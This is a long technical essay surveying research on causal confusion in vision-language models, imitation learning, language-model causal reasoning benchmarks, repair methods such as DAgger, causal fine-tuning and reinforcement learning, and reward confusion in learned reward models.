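The largest comparison so far, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), tested 194 public CLIP-type models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion captioned images. ImageNet measured ordinary object recognition. On CelebA, the models had to identify whether a person has blonde hair, and the person's gender could mislead them because few of the blonde people are men. On UrbanCars, they had to identify whether a car is an urban or a country type, and both the background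 and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, could suggest the wrong answer.

| | ImageNet, accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change when only model size increases | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

The correlations compare rankings, so 1 would mean that the larger model always scored higher. Size predicts how well a model recognises objects but hardly predicts how well it resists two misleading cues at once. The average loss of 4.2 points is weaker evidence that size does harm, because the individual changes were erratic, with 12 improvements and 13 losses. In one family, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4% with the first increase in size and rose to 50.4% with the next.

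Larger models may be better at using context. In UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues agreed with the car and 0.16 when both disagreed.

More data looks like the better remedy, but its benefit may be smaller than the correlation suggests. Sarridis and colleagues' comparison includes models trained on four amounts of unfiltered web images. Average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 21% with 13 million images to 41% with 128 million and 62% with about a billion. With 12.8 billion it was 61%, even though ImageNet accuracy rose from 54% to 75% between the two largest datasets. The models with the least data recognised only 4% of ImageNet pictures, so part of the gain on UrbanCars came from learning to recognise images at all.

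Sarridis and colleagues put more weight on curation. Models trained on one curated set of about two billion images averaged 78.7% accuracy in the worst group, against 54.1% for an unfiltered set of similar size. Other pairs of datasets in their results don't show this gap. For example, at about a billion images, the filtered and unfiltered versions of the same collection both averaged 62.0%. The averages also mix different model designs, so they can't isolate the effect of filtering.

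*From What to How* (2025), however, found that larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at telling true members of a class from pictures that only shared a misleading feature with them. The two findings may be compatible, since larger models also did better on CelebA, which has only one misleading cue.

Web training gives models robustness that goes beyond familiarity with the test images. According to *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), removing the training images most similar to standard tests hardly reduced performance. But a model that is robust to many changes can still depend on one thing that often appears with an object. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that CLIP's accuracy on pacifiers dropped by 69.1% when there was no baby in the picture.

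As with driving models, a drop in an image model's accuracy does not show which cue the model relied on. CounterAnimal, a dataset described in *SwordBench* (2026), contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal in usual surroundings and in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models are less accurate on the unusual pictures, but the background may not be the main reason. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), a method designed to remove the influence of the background left the accuracy gap almost unchanged for some models, at about 6 or 10 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to differences in viewpoint and scale, and to confusion between similar animals.

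Newer models that combine vision and language also have this problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading patterns from real questions about images and tested 15 large models, all released before the leading systems of late 2026. Even the best of them frequently relied on the patterns. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped with patterns the models had not seen, but somewhat reduced their overall performance.

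### Experiments that people have written down

A driving log records what a driver did but not why. Web text has the same gap, but it also contains reports of what happened when someone changed something. In the shorts example, watching customers cannot show how handing out shorts affects ice cream sales. A newspaper story about a vendor who gave away free shorts and sold no more ice cream than usual would show this directly, because the vendor, not the weather, decided who wore them.

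Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) make this point about scientific papers in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. The results in a paper still come from experiments, even if the reader didn't run them. A commenter on Kirk and Krueger's argument had also said that text teaches causality, but Lampinen and colleagues went further and asked whether a model could learn from records of experiments how to run its own.

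In the simplest task, five variables, A to E, influence one another through a causal graph that changes in every episode. The agent first has five turns, enough to set each variable once and see how the others respond. It must then make one named variable as large as possible. The expert that produced the recordings sets every variable in turn, works out the graph, and chooses the best intervention. A transformer learned to imitate this expert by behavioural cloning, from enough recordings that it never saw the same episode twice.

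In the training recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although a common cause could make them correlate. In the hardest test, D was the best variable to change to raise E. The cloned agent discovered this through its own experiments and earned close to the highest possible reward. It also matched the expert's choices more often than four simpler rules did. Two of those rules reused the experiment with the highest or largest result, and the other two relied on correlations.

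In a larger version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even in combinations that had never appeared in the recordings.

This success depended on the recordings containing interventions and their results, and on the agent being able to intervene during the test, where watching alone was not enough. It also depended on the expert not knowing the graph in advance and learning it from experiments that the recordings show in full. In the two-door example, the demonstrator already knew where the prize was. The expert here had no such private knowledge, so Lampinen and colleagues' result is compatible with Ortega and colleagues' negative one.

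Explanations helped agents learn harder tasks. In one task, objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties is relevant in each episode. The agent earns a reward for picking the object that is unique in that property, and it can first change the objects' features to find out which property is relevant. Agents learned to do this much more readily when they also had to predict short explanations, such as a statement that shape was the relevant property.

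Explanations helped even when the recordings were completely ambiguous. In another set of episodes, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so it was impossible to tell from the rewards which property mattered. When a different object was later unique in each property, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

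Lampinen and colleagues then turned the object task into text for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-token prediction. The prompt contained four worked episodes in which only two of the three properties ever mattered. Chinchilla could then solve episodes in which the third mattered, but only when the worked episodes included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had picked these examples for how well they worked on the two familiar properties, and the model chose from a short list of actions. The test therefore shows that offline pretraining can produce the ability, but it is weaker evidence of how often a model would use it without such help.

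Lampinen and colleagues used only small graphs without loops, and they expect models with interactive training to develop more robust strategies than passively trained ones.

### When observations contradict experiments

Web text contains some reports of experiments and far more ordinary correlations, and the two can disagree. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) tested what a language model does when they disagree. In Xun's artificial worlds, raising X raises Y, but a hidden confounder pushes X and Y in opposite directions, so observations show Y falling as X rises. Each prompt gives the model a few records from one world and asks what Y will be if someone sets X to a certain value.

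Three small models with about 26 million parameters each learned from prompts with different kinds of evidence. Xun also trained two larger models with 0.93 billion parameters. The table shows in how many of 50 worlds each model got the direction of the effect right.

| Evidence in the prompt | Right | Almost no effect | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
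| Experiments only | 41 | 5 | 4 |
| Observations and experiments, larger model | 12 | 18 | 14 |
| Experiments only, larger model | 14 | 33 | 3 |

(The larger model with mixed evidence gave usable answers for only 44 worlds.) The records are noisy enough that even a perfect reader of the experiments would reverse about 9% of worlds, so four reversals in 50 are no more than chance would produce. The failures in the first row are also unsurprising, because observations alone could not reveal the confounder. The second row matters most because the model still followed the observations in 19 worlds when the prompt contained the evidence it needed.

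Doubling the number of experiments in the prompt changed nothing, but with the observations deleted, the same model got the direction right in seven of nine worlds without further training. It had learned to use experimental evidence but stopped using it when observations were present. The effect grew with the number of observations. In a set of 37 worlds, one observation led to one reversal, two observations led to three, and four led to 11.

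Xun's explanation is similar to the one for the brake light. Most pairs of variables in the training worlds had no hidden confounder, so copying the observed correlation usually gave the right answer and lowered the loss. Raising the share of training questions about interventions from none to all led the model to predict larger effects, but did not steadily improve its predictions of their direction.

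Experimental data can also contain misleading regularities. Every effect in the main training worlds was positive, and the models learned this pattern. On 27 textbook problems with a negative effect, one of the two small models trained on experiments predicted a positive effect in 24 cases and the other in 25. Randomising the direction of effects during training taught the experiments-only model to identify it in familiar worlds, but a bias towards positive answers remained on the textbook problems.

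The contrast in reversal rates persisted in models 36 times larger, at 32% with mixed evidence and 6% with experiments only. This is weaker evidence about scale than it appears. The larger model was also much worse with experiments only, predicting almost no effect in 33 worlds. Both larger models trained for the same 20,000 steps as the small ones and may not have finished learning the task. They are also very small by current standards.

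### Benchmark scores in 2026

Much larger models now answer most textbook questions about causes correctly. The most widely used test is CLadder, released in 2023, which generates yes-or-no questions about correlations, interventions and counterfactuals (what would have happened if something had been different). Early models scored slightly above chance. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that current reasoning models regularly exceed 90%.

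Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores measure causal reasoning. Many questions give the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment, then ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. Comparing these two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer, whatever the causal graph. A random forest, a simple statistical model that combines many decision trees, reached 87% using superficial features of the text. When the researchers deleted the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions, the scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

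Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned the generator's patterns from CLadder questions in their training data. The deletion test doesn't establish this, because if the graph rarely changes the answer, even a model that understood it perfectly would lose little without it. NAVSIM had the same weakness in driving, where a planner could score well without seeing the traffic. Clarke and colleagues also found that models with high CLadder scores did no better than chance on CounterBench, a similar test, but there they asked the models for one-word answers, which left little room to reason through a problem.

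*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) introduces a benchmark that is harder to pass with such patterns. For each problem, it generates a new causal graph, a story and a table of data, and the model has to write and run its own analysis. In one story, farmers decide whether to irrigate based partly on how permeable their soil is. Permeability also affects erosion, but the data don't include it. For some problems, the right answer is that the data can't settle the question, so a model has to notice a hidden confounder instead of estimating an effect as if it weren't there.

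OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the right-or-wrong tasks, averaged over three runs. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 81.4%, and GPT-5.5 passed 81.0%. The exam had only about 34 such tasks, but GPT-6 Astra's lead is large, and it passed 94% of them in all three runs.

The strongest system in this test can therefore now mostly distinguish correlation from causation when the question is clearly posed. It is less clear how well models handle open-ended questions. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models on tracing the long-run consequences of an imagined change to the world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical changes than on social and historical ones.

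All these scores belong to finished systems, so they are not a direct test of offline training.

### Recall or causal knowledge

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models "cannot be causal", however well they answer causal questions. In their account, text contains statements about causes, and these statements follow patterns of their own. People write that the moon causes tides far more often than that tides cause the moon, so a model can learn the right answer as a correlation between words, without representing anything about gravity or water. They call the source of such patterns a meta-SCM. A structural causal model (SCM) is a graph with an equation for each variable, and a meta-SCM is an SCM whose variables encode causal facts about other SCMs.

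Lampinen and colleagues answered an earlier version of this claim, which held that recited causal knowledge should not be expected to generalise. Their agents used a causal link that was absent from every recording, so they can't have been reciting it and had instead learned a procedure for finding links. Zečević and colleagues' explanation fits a model that can answer questions about the moon and the tides better than it fits one that can investigate an unfamiliar system.

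If a model depends on remembered facts, replacing "smoking" and "cancer" with nonsense words should make its answers much worse. CLadder tested this and found essentially no change. Leban and colleagues changed only the story and the variable names in their problems, and results were also stable. Recall of particular causal facts is therefore a poor explanation for success on these tests.

Replacing the names in a question with nonsense words does not rule out every kind of recall, because a model may still recognize the template. After Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 2,000 CLadder questions, all four scored above 80% on other questions from the same generator, up from 52–64%. Training on causal queries seems to transfer less to different kinds of problems. In *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026), it raised a small model's score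 from 33% to 40% on problems derived from school mathematics.

A defender of the parrot view could reply that GPT-6 Astra has read many textbooks on confounding and recites methods instead of facts. That may well be true, but applying a remembered method to a new graph is what statistics students are supposed to learn. If the parrot view counts this as recitation, it no longer predicts failure in unfamiliar cases, which was what made it worth testing. It is more useful to ask whether a model applies the method when nobody mentions causes. Qwen3-VL disregarded the background only after an instruction, and Xun's model ignored experiments it was able to use. Both are much weaker than the best current systems, but a benchmark whose questions are explicitly causal would not reveal this kind of failure in any model.

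*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places an agent in an imaginary laboratory where a new causal model governs the properties of crystals in each episode. The agent receives some earlier measurements, can adjust one crystal's properties, and has to predict the resonance frequency of a second crystal. It also has to write down the causal graph it proposes. The graph's F1 score combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the agent found. A perfect score is 1.

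With six variables and only observations, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of episodes, but its graph score was only 0.47. It often solved the task without narrowing down the possible graphs. When it had fewer observations but could also run experiments, it predicted correctly in 80% of episodes and its graph score rose to 0.80.

Part of this gap is expected. To make the prediction, an agent only needs to fit the equation for frequency, which it can do without knowing how the other properties influence one another. It also often can't determine the direction of an influence from observations alone. The low graph score does mean that a correct prediction is weak evidence that the agent knows what would happen if someone changed another part of the system, but it doesn't prove that the agent reasons poorly.

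Other failures were avoidable. Agents used only about half of the permitted experiments, whether or not they succeeded, and unsuccessful runs tended to end with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own data. Requiring the agent to check its hypothesis against the data once raised GPT-5-mini's success rate with four variables from 48% to 60%. *ReplaySCM* (2026) found a similar limit in a simpler setting, where variables are only true or false and the researchers supply the experiments. Leading models often identified some of the causes but seldom found a complete mechanism that correctly predicted the results of new interventions.

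Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini the results of well-chosen experiments instead of letting it choose its own. Its prediction accuracy with four variables rose from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse. The agent apparently used the results as more observations to fit, and learned less about cause and effect from them than from experiments it had planned to test a hypothesis.

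## Experiments on repair by interaction, reinforcement learning and targeted data

Kirk and Krueger thought the argument in *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis* depended most on whether fine-tuning could correct what a model had learned in pretraining. They argued that causal confusion would still slow the development of general AI if fine-tuning worked only with large amounts of data that are hard to collect. If fine-tuning worked quickly, a model might improve abruptly once it stopped being confused, because it could then cope with many more situations.

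The repairs researchers have tested differ mainly in the information they add. Those that need the fewest resources make better use of existing data, while others collect an expert's answers or the results of the model's own actions.

### Continued training on new recordings

Kirk and Krueger pointed out that further training with the same predictive objective might only teach a model the misleading correlations of its new setting. In the shorts example, a model that continues training in a climate where only 10% of days are sunny will learn to forecast correctly there. But it will still predict ice cream 18 percentage points more often for people in shorts, even though handing out shorts has no effect.

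A small experiment would correct this. If a vendor chose the clothing of 200 customers at random, with 100 in each group, about 31.5% of each group would buy ice cream. The 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points, small enough to rule out an effect of 18 points. The model could learn from these 200 results by ordinary ERM. They are useful because the vendor, not the weather, determined the clothing.

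However, this experiment corrects only one effect of one action. A pretrained model may have learned thousands of misleading correlations, and running a separate experiment for each would require a lot of training. Repair would require little training only if few of those correlations matter for the model's task, or if correcting some of them also corrects others.

### Counterexamples already in the data

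Sometimes a model has already learned the right features but doesn't rely on them enough. A commenter on the 2022 argument made this point by citing *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). The last layer of a classifier combines the features computed by earlier layers into a score for each class. The proposed repair is to retrain only the last layer, on a small dataset in which the misleading cue no longer predicts the class.

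This repair worked in Roder and Schweighofer's tests on birds, which suggests that the network already had features for recognising them. But building the balanced dataset requires knowing the misleading cue, and the repair is not always complete. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy in the worst group, but that the model remains susceptible to misleading correlations.

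Retraining the last layer also can't add information that the input lacks, such as the weather in the shorts example.

When nobody knows the cue, a learner can look for the informative examples itself. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) tested this with offline reinforcement learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action from recorded actions and the rewards that followed. They trained several networks on the same recordings, measured how much the networks disagreed about an action's advantage over the alternatives, and trained more often on the examples with the most disagreement. A variant chose the examples with the largest prediction error.

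One of their tasks resembles the brake-light story. A simulated car must drive through a traffic light, usually behind other vehicles, and a yellow tile in the corner of the image flashes whenever the vehicle in front has stopped. Relying on the tile alone gives the right action in 98% of the recorded steps. With random sampling, the learner needed four times as many training steps to reach a good policy with the tile as without it. Sampling by disagreement nearly eliminated this delay.

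In a maze task, the goal was in the top right corner in 6,000 recorded episodes and in a random place in only 200. Active sampling matched random sampling's best score in half the training steps, but the final scores were similar. So in these two tasks, the learner could overcome the misleading cue without new data, and active sampling mainly sped this up.

The benefit was greater in the racing game Enduro, with the previous action printed on the screen. Active sampling achieved about 40% more reward than random sampling, even after long training. Gupta and colleagues also trained on random subsets of the recordings:

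| Share of recordings used | Reward, random sampling | Reward, sampling by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 470 | 780 |
| 70% | 570 | 850 |
| 90% | 660 | 1,000 |

Training on half the data with active sampling gave a higher reward than training on 90% of the data with random sampling. Gupta and colleagues conclude that collecting more data is unlikely to remove causal confusion if the data stay equally skewed. Their results only partly support this, since the reward from random sampling also rose by 40% between the smallest subset and the largest. They chose Enduro because it was one of the few games, among the 20 Atari games they tried, that showed the problem consistently.

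In all three tasks, the cause of the right action is visible. If it were hidden, useful examples would be harder to choose. A model can predict a record poorly because the record is rare, and more training on it then helps. But if the record depends on something the model can't observe, the prediction stays poor however often the model trains on it. Gupta and colleagues note that noisy records have an error that training cannot remove, and leave open how much this would affect the two ways of choosing examples.

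### Causal fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also introduce a misleading cue that pretraining did not. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address this in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* with a method that compares a model before and after fine-tuning. They used BERT, a small language model by current standards, to classify reviews as positive or negative. In one experiment, they inserted a string naming the website a review supposedly came from. The string agreed with the right answer in 90% of the training reviews, and in from 90% down to 10% of the test reviews.

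The method keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and trains a set of features, C, that should come out the same whether they are computed from the frozen copy or from the fine-tuned model. The idea is that whatever the two models share is more stable than what only one of them contains. A second set of features, Φ, summarises the individual words and is meant to pick up cues such as the inserted string. A classifier uses both. To make a prediction, it combines the review's own C with Φ from other reviews, chosen at random, and averages the results:

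P(Y | do(x)) ≈ average over Φ′ of P(Y | C, Φ′).

The average keeps the string in a review from having much direct effect on that review's prediction. The table shows F1 scores, which account for both false positives and false negatives. The two classes are equally common, so random guessing would score about 50.

| Training method | String right in 90% of test reviews | Right in 50% | Right in 10% |
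|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| Weight averaging | 91.3 | 69.6 | 47.4 |
| Causal fine-tuning | 90.6 | 70.1 | 49.2 |
| Word-level features Φ only | 89.8 | 51.2 | 12.6 |

Causal fine-tuning helped, but the repaired model still did no better than guessing when the string was usually wrong. The string's reliability falls by 80 percentage points from the first column to the last, and the score of a rule that used only the string would fall by the same amount. The ordinary model's score falls by 54 points and the repaired model's by 41, so by this measure the repair removed a little under a quarter of the dependence on the string.

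Weight averaging, which averages the model's parameters from several points in training, did almost as well as causal fine-tuning. In another experiment, where the misleading cue was common words such as "and", it did better. On Yelp reviews where the cue was right in only 10% of cases, weight averaging scored 62.9, compared with 58.4 for causal fine-tuning and 49.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. Much of the improvement is therefore possible without causal assumptions.

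One check by Yu and colleagues does support the idea behind their method. When they replaced the pretrained model's features with a second copy of the fine-tuned model's features, the score on the hardest test fell to 37.2, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. The pretrained model evidently contained useful information that fine-tuning had obscured.

The sentiment of a review is mostly visible in its text, so more data should also help here. Yu and colleagues found that with enough training data, ordinary and causal fine-tuning became indistinguishable on their task. Like other offline methods, theirs must assume a causal structure that the recorded data alone do not establish. They describe this structure as a guide for designing the training objective, not a literal account of language.

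### Expert answers where the learner goes

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, in which an expert gives the right actions for the situations the learner reaches. The learner then trains on these actions and all the earlier data, and the process repeats.

In the brake-light example, this quickly makes the misleading cue less useful. Suppose the policy that follows the light drives in a simulator for as long as the original recordings lasted. It never brakes, so the light is always off. If pedestrians are as common as before, the expert labels 10% of the new frames "brake", and the rule based on the light is wrong in all of those frames. That rule was wrong in 2% of the original frames but is wrong in 6% of the combined data, so using the pedestrian instead would lower the next policy's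 error rate by three times as much.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A linear policy steered using a small image of the track, and each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Training the cloned policy on more of the human expert's laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell after 15.

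In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck right against one, which never happened in the demonstrations, and adding more demonstrations did not help. The policy trained with the best version of DAgger travelled an average of 3,030 units along stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The cloned policy's input included its last six actions, so it may also have got stuck by copying its own inaction, but the experiment can't separate this cause from the lack of relevant demonstrations.

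A third test, on handwriting, is closer to language modelling. The task was to read a word one letter at a time, with the previous letter available as a clue. A model that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6%, even though the model had to rely on its own guess of that letter in the test. DAgger, which trained the model on those guesses, raised it to 85.5%.

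Errors can matter much more in longer sequences. Ross and colleagues cite a theoretical example of a predictor that errs with probability ε when given the correct previous output. If ε is 1%, the predictor makes an average of one mistake in 100 steps when it always gets correct inputs, but about 29 by their formula when it has to use its own outputs.

DAgger's guarantee depends on how easily the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. Over T steps, the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, where ε is the lowest error that a policy of the chosen type can achieve in the situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover in a few steps, u is small, but it can be as large as T if a single mistake can ruin the whole task, and the guarantee is then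 no better than for behavioural cloning. A hidden confounder can also keep ε high, because the expert's answers depend on something the learner can't observe.

In robot experiments, Wen and colleagues found that the number of expert answers needed varies greatly between tasks. In simple tasks, de Haan and colleagues needed fewer because they used the answers to choose among possible causal graphs.

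### Reinforcement learning as a source of experiments

Reinforcement learning does not require an expert present. A policy's choice of action depends only on its input and on chance, so a hidden variable can influence the action only through what the policy observes. The results therefore show the effect of the action itself, P(outcome | input, do(action)), which recordings of a better-informed demonstrator don't show. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* connects this point to Kirk and Krueger's argument. It suggests that developers have been scaling up the wrong kind of prediction, because a model that acts has to predict the consequences of its actions instead of a static dataset.

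In the two-door example, the deluded imitator expects a prize with 90% probability but finds one only half the time when it acts. A model that keeps predicting 90% has an average loss of about 1.74 bits per attempt, compared with 1 bit for a model that predicts 50%. Training on the results of its own actions therefore corrects the self-delusion, even with an ordinary predictive loss.

Rewards can have the same effect without any explicit prediction. In the slot-machine example, reinforcement learning would make long runs on a losing arm less likely, because such runs earn less than sequences where the policy tries another arm.

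But acting is not enough if the policy always acts the same way. Kirk and Krueger mention a bank that charges high interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. If the bank retrains its model on these customers, the new records will seem to confirm the original forecast. The records won't include how many customers would have repaid at a lower rate, because the bank never offered them one. To find out, it would have to offer that rate to some of them.

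Reinforcement learning has the same weakness when a pretrained policy almost never tries the right action. If the policy has a 1% chance of choosing that action on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in 32 attempts is about 28%. At 0.1%, the chance is about 3%. Pretraining can therefore limit what reinforcement learning discovers, even when the right action would earn a higher reward.

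Practice also has to include conditions where the misleading cue fails, as Tagor and colleagues' maze results showed. If the reward favours the wrong behaviour, more interaction can strengthen that behaviour.

Further training can also damage abilities that a model learned in pretraining. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, describe how this can happen in situations that the model does not encounter during fine-tuning. For example, a driving policy fine-tuned only in town might get worse on motorways without this showing up during fine-tuning.

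Keeping the original recordings in the training data is an inconsistent safeguard. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two methods of continuing training after learning from offline data, one that discards the recordings once interaction begins and one that keeps them. The first did much better on some tasks, and the second did much better on a simulated task with a robot hand. The paper explains such reversals by whether the pretrained policy or the recorded behaviour performs better. A causally confused clone of a good driver drives worse than the recorded driver, so there would be more reason to preserve the recorded behaviour than the clone's policy.

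### Training on questions about causes

Language models can also be trained on generated causal reasoning problems. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on such problems in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*. Each prompt described a causal graph with ten yes-or-no variables and gave all the probabilities needed for the answer. The questions were about observations, interventions or counterfactuals.

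In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to give the correct probabilities directly. In reinforcement learning, it wrote out its reasoning before answering, made 32 attempts at each question, and earned a reward mainly for correct final answers. The researchers used Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

With the two larger models, reinforcement learning gave better results than supervised fine-tuning on questions about observations and interventions, and on kinds of question the models had not trained on. Supervised fine-tuning gave better results with the smallest model, and on counterfactuals at every size. In an analysis of the written reasoning, reinforcement learning reduced mistakes in the larger models, including treating an intervention as an observation. Another language model did most of this analysis, and it agreed with a human check on such errors in 25 of 30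 cases.

A weak starting point can limit reinforcement learning, as it did for the smallest model. Before training, this model attempted the calculations but rarely got them right. After training, it no longer attempted them and often just stated an answer. If nearly all of a model's attempts are wrong, the rewards contain little information about which kind of reasoning to encourage. A commenter on the 2022 argument expected larger models to need less additional training to become good at causality, and the difference between the small and large models is consistent with that.

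The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because only one group of models reasoned before answering. On questions about observations and interventions, the 32-billion-parameter model did better when prompted to reason, without further training, than after supervised fine-tuning to answer directly, so part of the advantage comes from reasoning. Lu and colleagues cite other recent comparisons, including Chu and colleagues' *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), as evidence that supervised fine-tuning is a useful first step and that reinforcement learning can then improve generalisation considerably.

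*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a method between the two. A language model writes small programs that simulate causal systems, so running a program gives the correct answer to any question about an intervention or counterfactual. The model being trained attempts these questions, and supervised fine-tuning then trains it on only its correct solutions. The systems grow from two variables to eight as training proceeds. Most of the variables have nonsense names, so the model can't rely on remembered facts.

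This method produced the modest gain on school mathematics problems described earlier. It produced larger gains on its own kind of problem. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on its first attempt. For most problems, a correct solution had to predict every variable in the system.

| Model | Nonsense variables | Medical variables |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters, before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
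| The same model after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters, untrained | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, untrained | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

Training on the simulators raised the small model's score by 24 percentage points on the kind of problem it had practised and by 13 on medical problems, so about half of the improvement carried over. A slightly larger, newer model without this training still did better on the medical problems. Performance kept improving as the number of practice questions grew, and gradually increasing the size of the systems worked better than using only small or only large ones.

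In another test, a 7-billion-parameter model improved about as much when it trained on simulators it had written itself as when it trained on ones written by GPT-5. This suggests that a stronger model isn't needed to produce questions with reliable answers. The answers come from running the simulators, so errors in the model's reasoning about a system don't make them wrong.

The studies by Astorga and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues both show that a modest amount of training can improve calculations with a known causal model. They are weaker evidence that such training can repair causal confusion, because the prompt always contains the causal model. The language model never has to discover, for example, that the weather explains both why people wear shorts and why they buy ice cream.

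### Long tasks and the predicted limit

The strongest evidence that causal confusion does not prevent high competence comes from agents that carry out long tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

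An agent that often mistook its own guesses for facts would struggle with such tasks. If failures were spread evenly over a 27-hour task, a 50% success rate would mean that the agent had about a 2.5% chance of making an unrecoverable error per hour of human work. Software agents can limit the damage from false assumptions by changing one part of a program, running it and observing the result. They don't need a perfect causal model in advance if they test their assumptions often enough.

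*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is more directly relevant because it tests how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. Choosing a useful experiment requires a good idea of what different interventions would reveal, so this result is hard to reconcile with severe causal confusion about the systems the model was studying. The earlier agents in CausaLab, by contrast, made poor use of their experiments.

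These results are strong evidence against a low limit on the competence of current systems. They don't show that offline training alone would have been enough, because developers also train these systems extensively on the results of the systems' own attempts. They also don't show that the repair was modest, since training after pretraining can now be the larger part of the total, as it was for Cursor's Composer 1.5. Offline training may have had the predicted limit, with interactive training now making up for it.

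The results also come from areas where experiments are easy to run and answers are often easy to check. A software agent can run a failing program hundreds of times, but a medical system can't try different treatments on the same patient. In settings like medicine, a model may have to rely more on what it learned from recordings, which may omit the reasons for a doctor's choices.

Competence was also where Kirk and Krueger least expected causal confusion to be a barrier. They pointed out that many powerful capabilities might not require proper causal understanding, and that developers might concentrate on those. An agent that completes a 27-hour programming task has shown that its errors about software are rare or recoverable. Its success is much weaker evidence that it relies on the right features when a decision depends on a concept such as consent or harm.

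## Causal confusion in learned rewards and goals

Nobody can write a formula for whether an answer is considerate or harmful, so developers often train a second model to score behaviour and use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Because this reward model learns from recorded human judgements, it can be causally confused too. If it is, interaction during reinforcement learning trains the policy towards the wrong goal.

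### How a reward model credits the wrong feature

The recordings are usually comparisons. A person looks at two answers, or two clips of a robot, and picks the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the choice depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Training fits the reward function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. Because this is empirical risk minimization (ERM) on a fixed dataset, a feature that merely accompanies good behaviour can raise the learned reward as much as one that makes the behaviour good. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion.

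Suppose a robot feeds a patient, and the true reward falls by one point for every centimetre between the spoon and the mouth. In all the recordings, the spoon stays in front of the face. A reward model could then learn to subtract a point for every centimetre the spoon is in front of the mouth and add a point for every centimetre it is behind. This rule ranks every recording correctly, but it gives a spoon 20 centimetres behind the mouth a reward of +20, when the true reward is −20.

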